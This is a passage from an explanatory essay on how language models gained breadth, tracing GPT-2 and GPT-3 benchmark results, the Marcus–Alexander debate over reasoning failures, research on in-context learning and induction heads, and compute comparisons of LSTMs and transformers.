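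A third system from 2018 did have some breadth. Bryan McCann and colleagues at the software company Salesforce trained one network jointly on ten language tasks, including translation, summarisation and answering questions. They wrote every task as a question about a text, so the wording specified what the network had to do. The network combined recurrent layers with attention. It could perform all ten tasks with a single set of parameters months before GPT-2, but the team had chosen the tasks and supplied labelled examples for each.

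### GPT-2 and the tasks nobody trained it for

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explained why they doubted that adding tasks one at a time could lead much further. A typical system needed hundreds or thousands of examples to learn one task well. A system learning to do tasks in general might need as many tasks, because each task counts as one example. The two most ambitious projects until then had used 10 and 17 tasks.

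They relied instead on web text for the tasks. They collected pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links with a score of at least three from other users, as a rough sign that a person had found the page worthwhile. This gave them 40 gigabytes of text. They removed Wikipedia, because many standard tests draw on it.

The team trained four models, the largest of which was GPT-2, to predict this text and tested them without further training. For the reading test CoQA, they gave GPT-2 a passage, a conversation about the passage and the start of an answer. It scored 55 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the words of an answer match those of a human one. That score equalled or beat three of the four comparison systems, all of which had trained on the test's 127,000 questions and answers.

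The other results were much weaker. In the table, ROUGE and BLEU also measure how much the model's wording overlaps with a person's.

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (F1) | 55 | People: 89 |
| Summarising news (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | Three random sentences from the article: 21.0; best trained system: 32.8 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | Best system that learned without paired translations: 33.5 |
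| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | Slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary |
| Factual questions (% correct) | 4.1 | Systems that look up documents: 30 to 50 |

GPT-2 was not good enough to be a useful product, and Radford and colleagues said that its performance without task training was "still far from use-able". The results were more interesting as evidence of what it had learned without that training. To get a summary, the team added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") to the end of an article, which people online put before a short version of something long. Without it the score fell by 6.4 points, so the model had learned what usually follows those letters. The translations surprised the team, because they had deliberately filtered out pages in other languages. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 500 times less than similar research normally used. Performance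 also rose with model size across the tasks, and the smallest model got no more than 1% of the factual questions right.

Even the score of 55 needs some care, because GPT-2 often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the passage. About 15% of the news passages in the test were also in the training data, but this overlap added no more than about one point to the overall score. The training data could not have included the questions and answers, because CoQA came out after the team had stopped collecting links.

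Unlike AlphaZero and the Salesforce network, GPT-2 performed tasks that its developers had never set as training tasks, and it used the same parameters for all of them. It mostly performed them badly, so it meets only part of the standard for a first real step in breadth.

### What GPT-3 changed

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Its design was almost the same as GPT-2's, but it had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many, and was trained on about fourteen times as much text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on each task in up to three ways. "Zero-shot" tests gave the model only an instruction, "one-shot" tests added one worked example, and "few-shot" tests added as many examples as would fit in the input, usually between 10 and 100. None of these tests changed the model's parameters.

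| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage, F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | Over 90 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions, %) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, %) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions, %) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage, %) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
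| HellaSwag (most sensible ending, %) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

GPT-3 scored 85 on CoQA, up from GPT-2's 55, and answered 29.9% of Natural Questions correctly, up from 4.1%. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 used only the information stored in its parameters, yet it beat a system that had trained on TriviaQA questions and could search 21 million documents.

The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage, but a language model has no way of knowing that the passage must end there. GPT-2 often lost points for a word that continued the sentence without finishing it. When Brown and colleagues showed GPT-3 several example passages with a blank at the end and the missing word filled in, its accuracy rose by ten percentage points. The same examples lowered the accuracy of their smallest model by almost twenty points. Averaged over 42 tests, few-shot scores also rose faster with model size than zero-shot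 scores. The larger models knew more and were also better at using examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether the models learned new tasks from the examples or recognised tasks already covered in training.

GPT-3 did poorly on ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, and on the reading tests RACE and QuAC. It also scored well below people on HellaSwag, where they get 95.6%. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-3 still did worse than specially trained models on SuperGLUE, a collection of difficult language tests, and on SQuAD2, a reading test that includes questions with no answer. The GPT-3 team admitted that they had tried to remove the test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and training the model again would have cost too much. They analysed the overlap and concluded that it made little difference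 on most tests. They marked or left out any scores they thought it might have inflated.

The improvement surprised people partly because it required so few new ideas. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers who met to discuss GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more data. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took this as support for the view that intelligence is mostly a matter of simple networks, varied experience and enough computing power. He also compared GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, a superb Go player that preceded AlphaZero and played no other game. GPT-3 took about twice as much computation to train as OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, and it could answer quiz questions, translate, unscramble words and do short sums.

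GPT-3 therefore has a better claim than GPT-2 to be the first real step in breadth. It was a single trained system, its developers had not prepared it for the tasks it was tested on, and it matched or beat purpose-built systems on a few of them. The claim covers only breadth, because ULMFiT came earlier in transfer and the few-shot results don't settle the question of skill acquisition.

### Marcus's trophies and cookies

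Gary Marcus argued in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, that this line of work was failing. In an essay in The Gradient, he treated GPT-2 as a test of an old philosophical question. Empiricists such as John Locke thought the mind starts out almost blank and learns nearly everything from experience. Nativists such as Noam Chomsky, and Marcus himself, think it starts with built-in structure, such as principles of grammar or an idea of what a physical object is. GPT-2 had almost nothing built in and an enormous amount of text to learn from, so Marcus reasoned that it should have come to understand language if Locke was right.

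Marcus granted that GPT-2 wrote fluent prose, kept to a topic and handled typing errors well. Given a prompt whose speaker grew up in Athens, it continued that the speaker was fluent in Greek. But it could not keep track of simple events. When he gave it a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, it gave the total as five. For one cookie on each of four plates, its total was 24 cookies, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". Its answers also varied between attempts. Given a prompt about a man from Delphi, which included the fact that Delphi is in Greece, it gave his language as Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic". Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot test that Marcus had presented at a conference the month before.

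Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had told The New Yorker that predicting the next word *perfectly* would amount to understanding. Marcus disagreed, concluding from GPT-2's failure on the trophy sentence that "prediction does not equal understanding". He argued that Shakespeare's audience understood the comparison of someone to a summer's day, though they could not have predicted it. Understanding the trophy sentence means working out what has happened on the table, but GPT-2 had only predicted that a number should come next. Marcus saw this as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches.

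The Shakespeare example doesn't answer Sutskever. He had claimed that nothing could predict perfectly without understanding, and the example shows that people can understand a sentence without having predicted it. The trophy example is better, but it also supports Sutskever. A model that predicts only "some number" predicts less well than one that predicts "three", so training does push toward the right answer. Marcus needed to show that this push would never be strong enough, and he couldn't show that from the failures of one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

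### The same questions, put to later models

Users with access to GPT-3 soon tried his questions on it. One of them set the questions in an imaginary conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking. In the reply GPT-3 wrote for Hawking, two plates with one cookie each held two cookies, but three such plates held eight. GPT-3 then also wrote the user's next line, which corrected the mistake. It later gave sensible answers to questions about dropping an anvil on a foot and drinking hydrochloric acid. Another user needed about twenty attempts to get the correct answer, eight, for the number of cookies on four plates with two on each.

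People disagreed about what such results meant. Branwen argued that a right answer shows the model has the knowledge, while a wrong one may only show that the prompt was poor. This gives the model too much credit when the answer is a small number, because twenty attempts will often include the right one by luck. The argument is more convincing for longer answers, because there are far more ways to get them wrong.

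Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied with new examples of failure in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 article for MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran a fairly small number of prompts for them. In one story, someone with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with a stained suit go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis acknowledged that GPT-3 got the juice question right when they recast it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. But they objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, so a user who doesn't already know the answer can't rely on the model. That is a fair description of GPT-3, whether or not one thinks it understands anything.

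In 2022, Scott Alexander returned to the argument in *My Bet*. He gave the prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 in their original wording, and checked each one with a similar prompt in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. The new version got five to seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is. It got four right and one half right out of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. It now counted three trophies and four cookies, and treated the juice as harmless. Alexander described a cycle in which a critic names a simple task that supposedly needs real intelligence, a bigger model does the task a year or two later, and the critic moves on to a slightly harder one.

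Alexander also disputed some of Marcus's marking. The newer model wrote that someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, was fluent in Spanish, an answer Marcus had marked wrong when GPT-2 gave it. But Americans rarely mention that they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a reasonable guess about how such a sentence would continue. When Alexander asked for the person's most likely first language, the model wrote English.

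The full title of Alexander's post attributes the improvement to size, but his comparison can't establish that, because by 2022 OpenAI had also used people's ratings of answers to train versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions. It reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The choice of prompts also favors the newer model, because an earlier model had failed all of them. These models' answers vary, so the earlier model would probably have got some of the prompts right on a second attempt. The improvement looks too large to be explained by this alone, but fifteen prompts are a small sample.

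Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but he thought they still had the same underlying fault, the lack of an internal model of the world. He said they had simply seen more text and were still easy to break. He offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis free access to GPT-4, they would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to win.

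The bet would not have settled the argument. Two determined people with a day to spare could find reasoning failures in almost anyone, so finding some is weak evidence of whether a system has a model of the world. Alexander tried the questions on a five-year-old, who got 73% right against 63% for GPT-3, and nobody concludes that five-year-olds lack a model of the world. How often a system fails, and on what, is more informative. But Alexander acknowledged that his record of corrected examples also has limits. Someone could patch ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched keywords, to stop it making a particular silly mistake, and it would still understand nothing. He thought there was a nearly even chance that scaling alone could produce human-like reasoning.

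The original prompts would be a poor test of the models of 2025 and 2026, because the prompts and their correct answers have been on the web for years. On broader tests of the same abilities by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 was already far ahead of GPT-4 in mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning in 2025. By late 2026, the failures that companies report are in longer work, such as the freelance projects on which Claude Fable 5.2 often falls short. Marcus was wrong to treat GPT-2's mistakes as a sign that the approach had reached its limit. His complaint about reliability still applies, but now to projects that take people hours or days rather than to simple problems such as counting cookies.

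## Learning a task from the prompt

GPT-3 did better on most tests when its prompt included worked examples, although the examples left its parameters unchanged. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is the strongest candidate for a new kind of generality in language models, because a system that can pick up a task from its input needs no new programming or training for that task. Suppose a user gives a model this prompt:

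```
pear → morv
hammer → telk
plum → morv
chisel →
```

The rule is that fruits are "morv" and tools are "telk", so the right continuation is "telk". Both labels are made up, so this rule is very unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. But the model may well have learned from that data that a chisel is more like a hammer than a plum, and that such lists usually follow a rule. Researchers disagree about how much of a correct answer comes from the examples and how much from pretraining.

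### Induction heads

An attention head is one of the attention operations in a transformer layer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that together continue a pattern. If token A came just before token B earlier in a text, the pair makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again.

One of their sample texts was the first paragraph of Harry Potter, which mentions "Mrs Dursley". Treating each word as one token, this is what happens when the model later reaches another "Mrs":

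1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has copied information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also contains the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head calculates its keys from this added information. The query at the new "Mrs" therefore matches the key at "Dursley", and that position gets most of the attention weight.
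3. The induction head copies the value at "Dursley" into the current position, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

The mechanism needs two layers because the induction head uses information that the previous-token head writes. It follows a general rule rather than recalling familiar phrases, so it works for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by running models on repeated random sequences of tokens, which no training text could have helped to predict. The rule can also produce wrong predictions. While these heads were forming, one model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the paragraph, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

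Exact copying would also give the wrong answer for the chisel. The prompt ends with an arrow, which "morv" has followed twice and "telk" only once. The right answer depends on a looser match between "chisel" and "hammer". In a model with 13 billion parameters, the team found induction heads that made such matches. One linked words to their translations in English, French and German. Another dealt with short phrases followed by category numbers. After "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which had the same pattern of month and animal, rather than "grey bird", which only shared a word. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention in the right places.

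The team also followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Between 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 on the usual logarithmic scale, and induction heads formed in the same period. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Models with one layer, which cannot form induction heads, hardly improved until the team changed the design so that one layer was enough to form them. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. The team did not run this test on its large models, where the evidence was mostly that in-context learning improved at the same time as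 induction heads formed.

### Heads that represent a task

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) directly tested the ability to do a task from examples, which is different from predicting the 500th token of a novel. They gave 12 models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, prompts with ten examples and a query, and compared induction heads with what they call function-vector heads.

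To find function-vector heads, researchers recorded a head's average output over many prompts for the same task. Then they took a prompt for that task, shuffled the answers in its examples so that they no longer showed the rule, and inserted the recorded average. If this made the right answer more likely, the head's output must have carried information about what the task was.

Switching off function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Switching off induction heads while leaving the strongest function-vector heads in place had little effect, and in models with more than a billion parameters it reduced accuracy about as much as switching off heads at random. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. So the two teams had mostly measured different things and called them by the same name. Many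 function-vector heads started out as induction heads and changed during training, but none changed the other way. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that copying patterns is a step toward representing tasks.

Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial token sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance without these heads, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than it did with them.

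If a head's output represents "fruits are morv, tools are telk", the model must have learned that rule from the prompt. But if it represents "translate into French", the model may only have used the examples to select an ability it already had. We can't tell from the heads which case is typical.

### Learning or selecting

Some researchers think in-context learning mainly selects from what the model learned in pretraining. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the examples in a prompt as activating the right part of the knowledge in the model's parameters. In a mathematical version of this view, the model learns a set of tasks and how common each one is during pretraining, then uses the examples as evidence about which task the prompt comes from. Others think pretraining gives the model a method for working out new rules.

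When a language model performs a task after a few examples in its prompt, it may be learning the task from those examples or using what it already learned in training. The two explanations predict different results when the task cannot have appeared in the training data or when the examples contain errors, so researchers have tested models under both conditions.

| Test | If the model selects | If the model learns |
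|---|---|---|
| A task absent from training | It fails or falls back on a familiar task | It succeeds, given enough examples |
| Wrong answers in the examples | They do little harm if the task is still recognisable | The model follows them |
| More examples | They stop helping once the task is clear | They help until they have pinned down the rule |

Early evidence was mixed on whether models could learn new tasks from the prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Min and colleagues in which models still did some tasks well when the answers in the examples were random. It also cites an essay with examples of apparently new tasks that models learned from the prompt. Nobody could be sure that those tasks were new, because the training data was too large to check. Several teams therefore trained small transformers on numbers instead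 of text, so that they knew exactly which tasks each model had been trained on.

### Fitting functions from examples

Garg and colleagues used tasks with a hidden list of 20 weights. The output is the sum of 20 input numbers, each multiplied by its weight. With only two weights, a prompt might show that the input (3, 1) gives 5 and that (1, 4) gives −2. The weights must then be 2 and −1, so the input (2, 2) gives 2. With 20 weights, 20 examples are normally enough to work them all out.

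The team trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on such prompts, each with new weights, and tested it on weights it had not seen. They scaled the error so that always answering zero would score 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard method for such problems, is exact with 20 or more examples. With fewer, the transformer was about as accurate as least squares too.

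The model cannot have done this just by picking from weights it had memorised. It saw about 32 million sets of weights in training, but even the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2. The team also trained another model on only 10,000 sets. It was nearly as accurate as the original, even though the best match among those sets would have left an error of about 0.5. The parameters must therefore have contained some method for solving such problems.

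The method worked under some changes in conditions but not others. In one test, the examples all had the same pattern of positive and negative inputs, and the query had a different one. The error after 40 examples was still only 0.004. When the team made all the inputs three times as large, the error rose to 0.58.

They also trained transformers on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. After 100 examples of an unseen tree, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for learning trees. The transformer had an advantage because it had trained only on trees of this type. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when the team gave it only the signs of the inputs, which were the only information the trees used.

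### How many training tasks are enough

Garg and colleagues had mostly trained their model on an unlimited number of tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied that number. Their tasks had eight weights and slightly noisy outputs, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples. They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The *selector* averages only the sets of weights used in training, according to how well each set fits the examples. *Ridge regression* is a standard method that can produce any set of weights.

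With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the selector. It was close to perfect on familiar tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression.

The team then trained the transformer for longer on the same tasks. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, the extra training made it more like the selector, as expected, because the selector is the best possible predictor for the training tasks. With more than about 33,000, the extra training made it more like ridge regression, even though the selector would still have scored better in training. With that many training tasks, the transformer solved new ones about as well as ridge regression did.

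The threshold roughly doubled each time the team doubled the number of weights, but the range of possible tasks grew much faster. The transformer therefore did not need training tasks close to every task it might be given.

So the same design can select or learn, depending on how varied its training is. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found both kinds of predictor in two other settings, drawing balls from urns and sorting items into classes. Selection also needs less evidence. In calculations for artificial sequences, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that a predictor given the training tasks was near its best after about 100 items, while one that worked out the rule from the sequence alone needed about 10,000 to catch up. When the prompt is short, a model trained on many tasks will often do better by selecting among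 them.

### Outside the families seen in training

The "new" tasks that Raventós and colleagues used differed from the training tasks only in their weights. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tried a different kind of task in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained a transformer the same size as Garg's on two families of functions, straight lines and waves.

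The model continued a line when the examples came from a line, and a wave when they came from a wave. The team then tested it on the sum of a line and a wave, which is a wave that climbs or falls along a slope. Its predictions were reasonable when one of the two dominated, but when both contributed substantially, they were erratic and fitted neither the examples nor the sum. The model also failed on waves much faster or slower than almost all those in training, where such waves made up only about 100 of the billion examples. The team concluded that a transformer's in-context learning may depend more on what its training data covers than on any built-in capacity to generalise.

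These results are compatible with those of Garg and colleagues, because their transformer learned unseen functions from a family it had trained on, while Yadlowsky's was tested on functions from outside its training families. The small models acquired a way of learning that worked for one family of tasks and mostly failed outside it, so neither "selecting" nor "learning" is a very good description of what they did.

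*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that learning from the prompt cannot work on test tasks totally unrelated to the training tasks, because no learning method works for everything. For language models, the limit depends on how wide a range of tasks a large part of the internet covers. Yadlowsky and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows how to divide natural language into families of tasks, so their result does not transfer directly to language models. A sloping wave is unfamiliar to a model trained on two kinds of curve, but it is much harder to think of an office task that combines things the internet has never combined.

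### Language models with swapped labels

Researchers can make a task unfamiliar to a language model by changing what its labels mean. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) used some prompts in which every example had the wrong label, such as "negative" for praise and "positive" for complaints. Small models still gave the usual labels. Large models, from families that included GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, could follow the examples. They were also better than small models at using meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", as in the chisel prompt.

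This counts against the simplest version of selection, in which the model recognises the task as judging reviews and then judges them as usual. A defender could reply that the stock of tasks also includes "judge reviews with the labels swapped", because the internet contains codes and word games. But if the stock includes "follow whatever rule the examples show", selecting that task is the same as learning.

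Pretraining still strongly influences how models learn from the prompt. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with normal ones. A learner with no previous knowledge would find the two tasks equally hard.

### Copying or combining

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which copying an example and applying a rule give different answers. A prompt defines four word endings: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations on made-up words, such as "zud-or-um" for one big zud. The model must then give the word for many big wugs. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies from the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". The endings change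 with every prompt, so the model cannot know them in advance.

Of 17 models, eight clearly favoured the right answer, six favoured the copied one and three were in between. Size did not determine which answer a model favoured. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied, while a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 combined the endings correctly.

The team also tested saved copies of the model OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its training. Early on, the ending in the nearest example had the most influence on the answer. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the word "many" in the question became more influential than that ending. The model picked the right form from four options more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and began to write it without options after about 3.6 trillion. Combining rules from the prompt takes far more training than copying patterns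 with induction heads, which appeared within the first 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied.

Models learned to produce the missing form after additional training on artificial documents that defined endings and then required them. Training on exercises based on real documents, in which a text defined a label and then used it, made a model better at following redefined labels but did not help with the endings. In-context learning therefore looks more like several abilities, each of which improves with the right practice, than one general ability. This fits Yadlowsky and colleagues' emphasis on what the training data covers.

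### Learning a language from the prompt alone

The strongest recent evidence for learning comes from a model that had no real tasks to select from. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a transformer only on sequences from artificial sources with some hidden structure, then gave it Wikipedia text in six languages. Its predictions steadily improved with more text in the input, although its parameters did not change. Its training had included no sentences in any language, so what it knew about these languages must have come from the prompt. It also learned to count, compare the sizes of numbers and do rough addition.

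The model learned slowly, however. Even with a full input of a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, it predicted Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models, which have been trained on trillions of tokens of real text. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a very wide range of things in context if its training is varied enough. It does not show how much of this kind of learning an ordinary language model does when it gets five examples and a question.

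### Limits in recent large models

Larger and newer models still have trouble with unfamiliar material in the prompt. *CL-bench* (2026) gives models documents containing knowledge they should not have from pretraining, then sets tasks that depend on that knowledge. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of 1,899 tasks. This is far below the near-perfect scores that models of its generation got on many older tests, though the models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

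Models can have trouble using what they have learned from a prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models had to infer how a set of states was connected, for example in a line, and then apply a rule to that layout. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often did much better than smaller open models, but did not fully solve the task. A further test, which described the layout explicitly, indicated that the models could learn the rule from the examples. They had more trouble applying it to a layout they had inferred themselves.

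More examples do not always help either. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of four models with up to 8 billion parameters rose with the first examples, peaked and then declined. In two models built for long inputs, one of them larger, accuracy dropped sharply after about 900 examples. A good learner should not get worse with more evidence, though the problem may be how models handle long inputs rather than how they learn. In the same study, three examples in the prompt helped as much as fine-tuning on 5,000. Three examples contain very little information, so the model must already have had most of the competence needed for that task.

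In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) propose a theory of how a model could perform long tasks that never occurred in pretraining but break down into steps that did. The model can select a familiar subtask at each step, so only the sequence is new. But errors accumulate. If each step is 99% reliable and any error spoils the result, a task of 50 steps succeeds only about 60% of the time. The theory suggests one reason why reasoning models might manage tasks that are too hard for a model that has to answer at once.

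### What the prompt adds to skill acquisition

The two views lead to very different scores on Chollet's measure of intelligence, which gives a system a lower score the more experience it needs to acquire a skill. If in-context learning is selection, the model acquired the skill during pretraining, and the examples only brought it out. Its experience then amounts to trillions of tokens, which makes it a very inefficient learner. If the model learns the task from the examples, pretraining might count as background, like the earlier life of a person who picks up a card game.

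Transformers can learn rules that were not in their training data, and memorised tasks cannot account for the results of Garg and colleagues or Raventós and colleagues. But in both cases the models acquired this ability by training on many closely related problems. Large language models are trained on a far wider range of problems, which is why the chisel prompt is easy for them. They learn new rules of a familiar kind efficiently, but there is much less evidence that they can learn an unfamiliar kind of rule from a few examples.

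This is still more than earlier systems could do. Long before GPT-3, researchers had built networks that learned from examples in their input, but they deliberately trained the networks to do this. Garg and colleagues trace this work back to at least 2001. Nobody designed GPT-3's training for this purpose, yet it could learn from examples across many kinds of task. That is a partial advance in skill acquisition, since the learning is limited mostly to familiar kinds of rule and is lost when the conversation ends.

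## Whether the transformer itself made the difference

The transformer was not enough by itself to produce the new generality, since the translation models of 2017 were transformers and each did only one job. GPT-3 also had a training goal that covers many tasks at once, a very large and varied body of text, and far more computing power than earlier models. ELMo and ULMFiT had already pretrained recurrent networks on text. To separate the transformer's effect from the effects of training and scale, researchers train different designs on the same text with the same amount of computation and compare the results.

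### The network that came before

The standard recurrent network before 2017 was the LSTM ("long short-term memory"), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each token, it updates every number c in that list:

new c = f × old c + i × g

Here g is new information, which the network calculates from the current token and its own previous output. The network uses the same inputs to calculate the "gates" f and i, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, and i sets how much of g to add.

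Suppose one of these numbers records that the subject of a sentence is plural. If f is 0.99 at every token, about 60% of that signal is left after 50 tokens. If f is 0.9, only about half a percent is left. An LSTM can learn to keep f close to 1 for important facts, but its memory has a fixed size, so a long article has to fit into the same space as a short sentence. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token and can look up any of them, although this takes more computation as the input grows.

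The LSTM is also a poor fit for modern hardware. Its gates at token 500 depend on its output at token 499, which depends on the one at token 498, and so on. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps, one after another, while graphics processors get their speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once. Engineers can feed in many texts side by side, but each text still takes 1,000 steps. A transformer avoids this token-by-token sequence in training.

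### LSTMs and transformers on the same text

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on an extended version of GPT-2's web text, with inputs of 1,024 tokens. With equal numbers of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the input as well as the transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens. One would expect this pattern if the LSTM's weakness is its memory.

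Among transformers, the details of the design had little effect on the loss, which is the average penalty for poor predictions (lower is better). A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Size mattered much more. Each doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked how much computation each design needs to reach the same loss. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. No model can predict text perfectly, and the team estimated that the loss could not fall below 1.9. They fitted the rest with a curve:

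loss − 1.9 = A ÷ C^α

C is the amount of computation, and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the computation therefore removes about 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss and about 14% of the LSTM's. This difference compounds with each further tenfold increase.

| Point of comparison | How much less computation the transformer needs |
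|---|---|
| Loss 3.4 above the minimum | 7.9 times |
| Loss 2.5 above the minimum | 29 times |
| An LSTM trained on a 2017 computing budget | About 77 times |
| An LSTM trained on a 2023 computing budget | 352 times, for an early type of transformer |

The 2017 result is close to earlier estimates, which Gundlach and colleagues give as 60 times and 20 to 50 times. The 2023 result is much less certain, because it depends on extending the curves to more than ten thousand times the computation used in the experiments. The team estimated the total gain in efficiency by 2023, including other improvements, at 3,360 times. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, this total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

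The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years finding good training settings for large transformers, and nobody has done the same for large LSTMs. The LSTMs in the experiment had a single layer, and their training traced errors back through only 32 tokens at a time. On the other hand, the team counted arithmetic operations but ignored how many a chip can do at once, which leaves out one of the transformer's main practical advantages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that progress in AI algorithms has mostly favoured large scales. That conclusion is too strong if it rests on models this small, but the evidence does point that way.

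### No jump in 2017

Language-modelling scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of predicting text, had improved fairly smoothly since at least 2014. They continued to improve at roughly the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models came out, without the jump that might be expected from a major advance. Progress may have been somewhat faster after 2017, but the record is too short to be sure.

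The transformer's advantage grows with model size, which would explain part of this. The Penn Treebank has only about a million words of training text, far too little for large models. Progress can also look steady through a change of method if one design takes over just as researchers run out of ways to improve the last. The smooth scores are therefore weak evidence that LSTMs would have done as well in 2020, though they are good evidence against a sudden leap in 2017.

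The blogger nostalgebraist, who wrote about GPT-2 as evidence in linguistics, at first thought it plausible that the transformer's structure was specially suited to language. About a year later, nostalgebraist called it just a "good default architecture" for the computing power then available. Two OpenAI papers from 2020 prompted the change. The first, by Kaplan and colleagues, made it seem more likely that an LSTM would behave like GPT-2 given much more data and computation. The second showed that what researchers knew about transformers from text also held for images, video and mathematics.

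The first reason looks weaker now, because Gundlach's results suggest that the LSTM would need vastly more computation. The second reason has held up better, but a design that works on many kinds of data is arguably more important for general intelligence than one specially suited to language.

### Which networks learn from examples

A low loss does not guarantee that a model can learn a task from its prompt. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested this ability with handwritten characters from many alphabets. In training, a network saw eight characters, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorising the labels. The test used two characters that the network had never seen, with four examples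 of each and the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the network could get the answer only from the examples.

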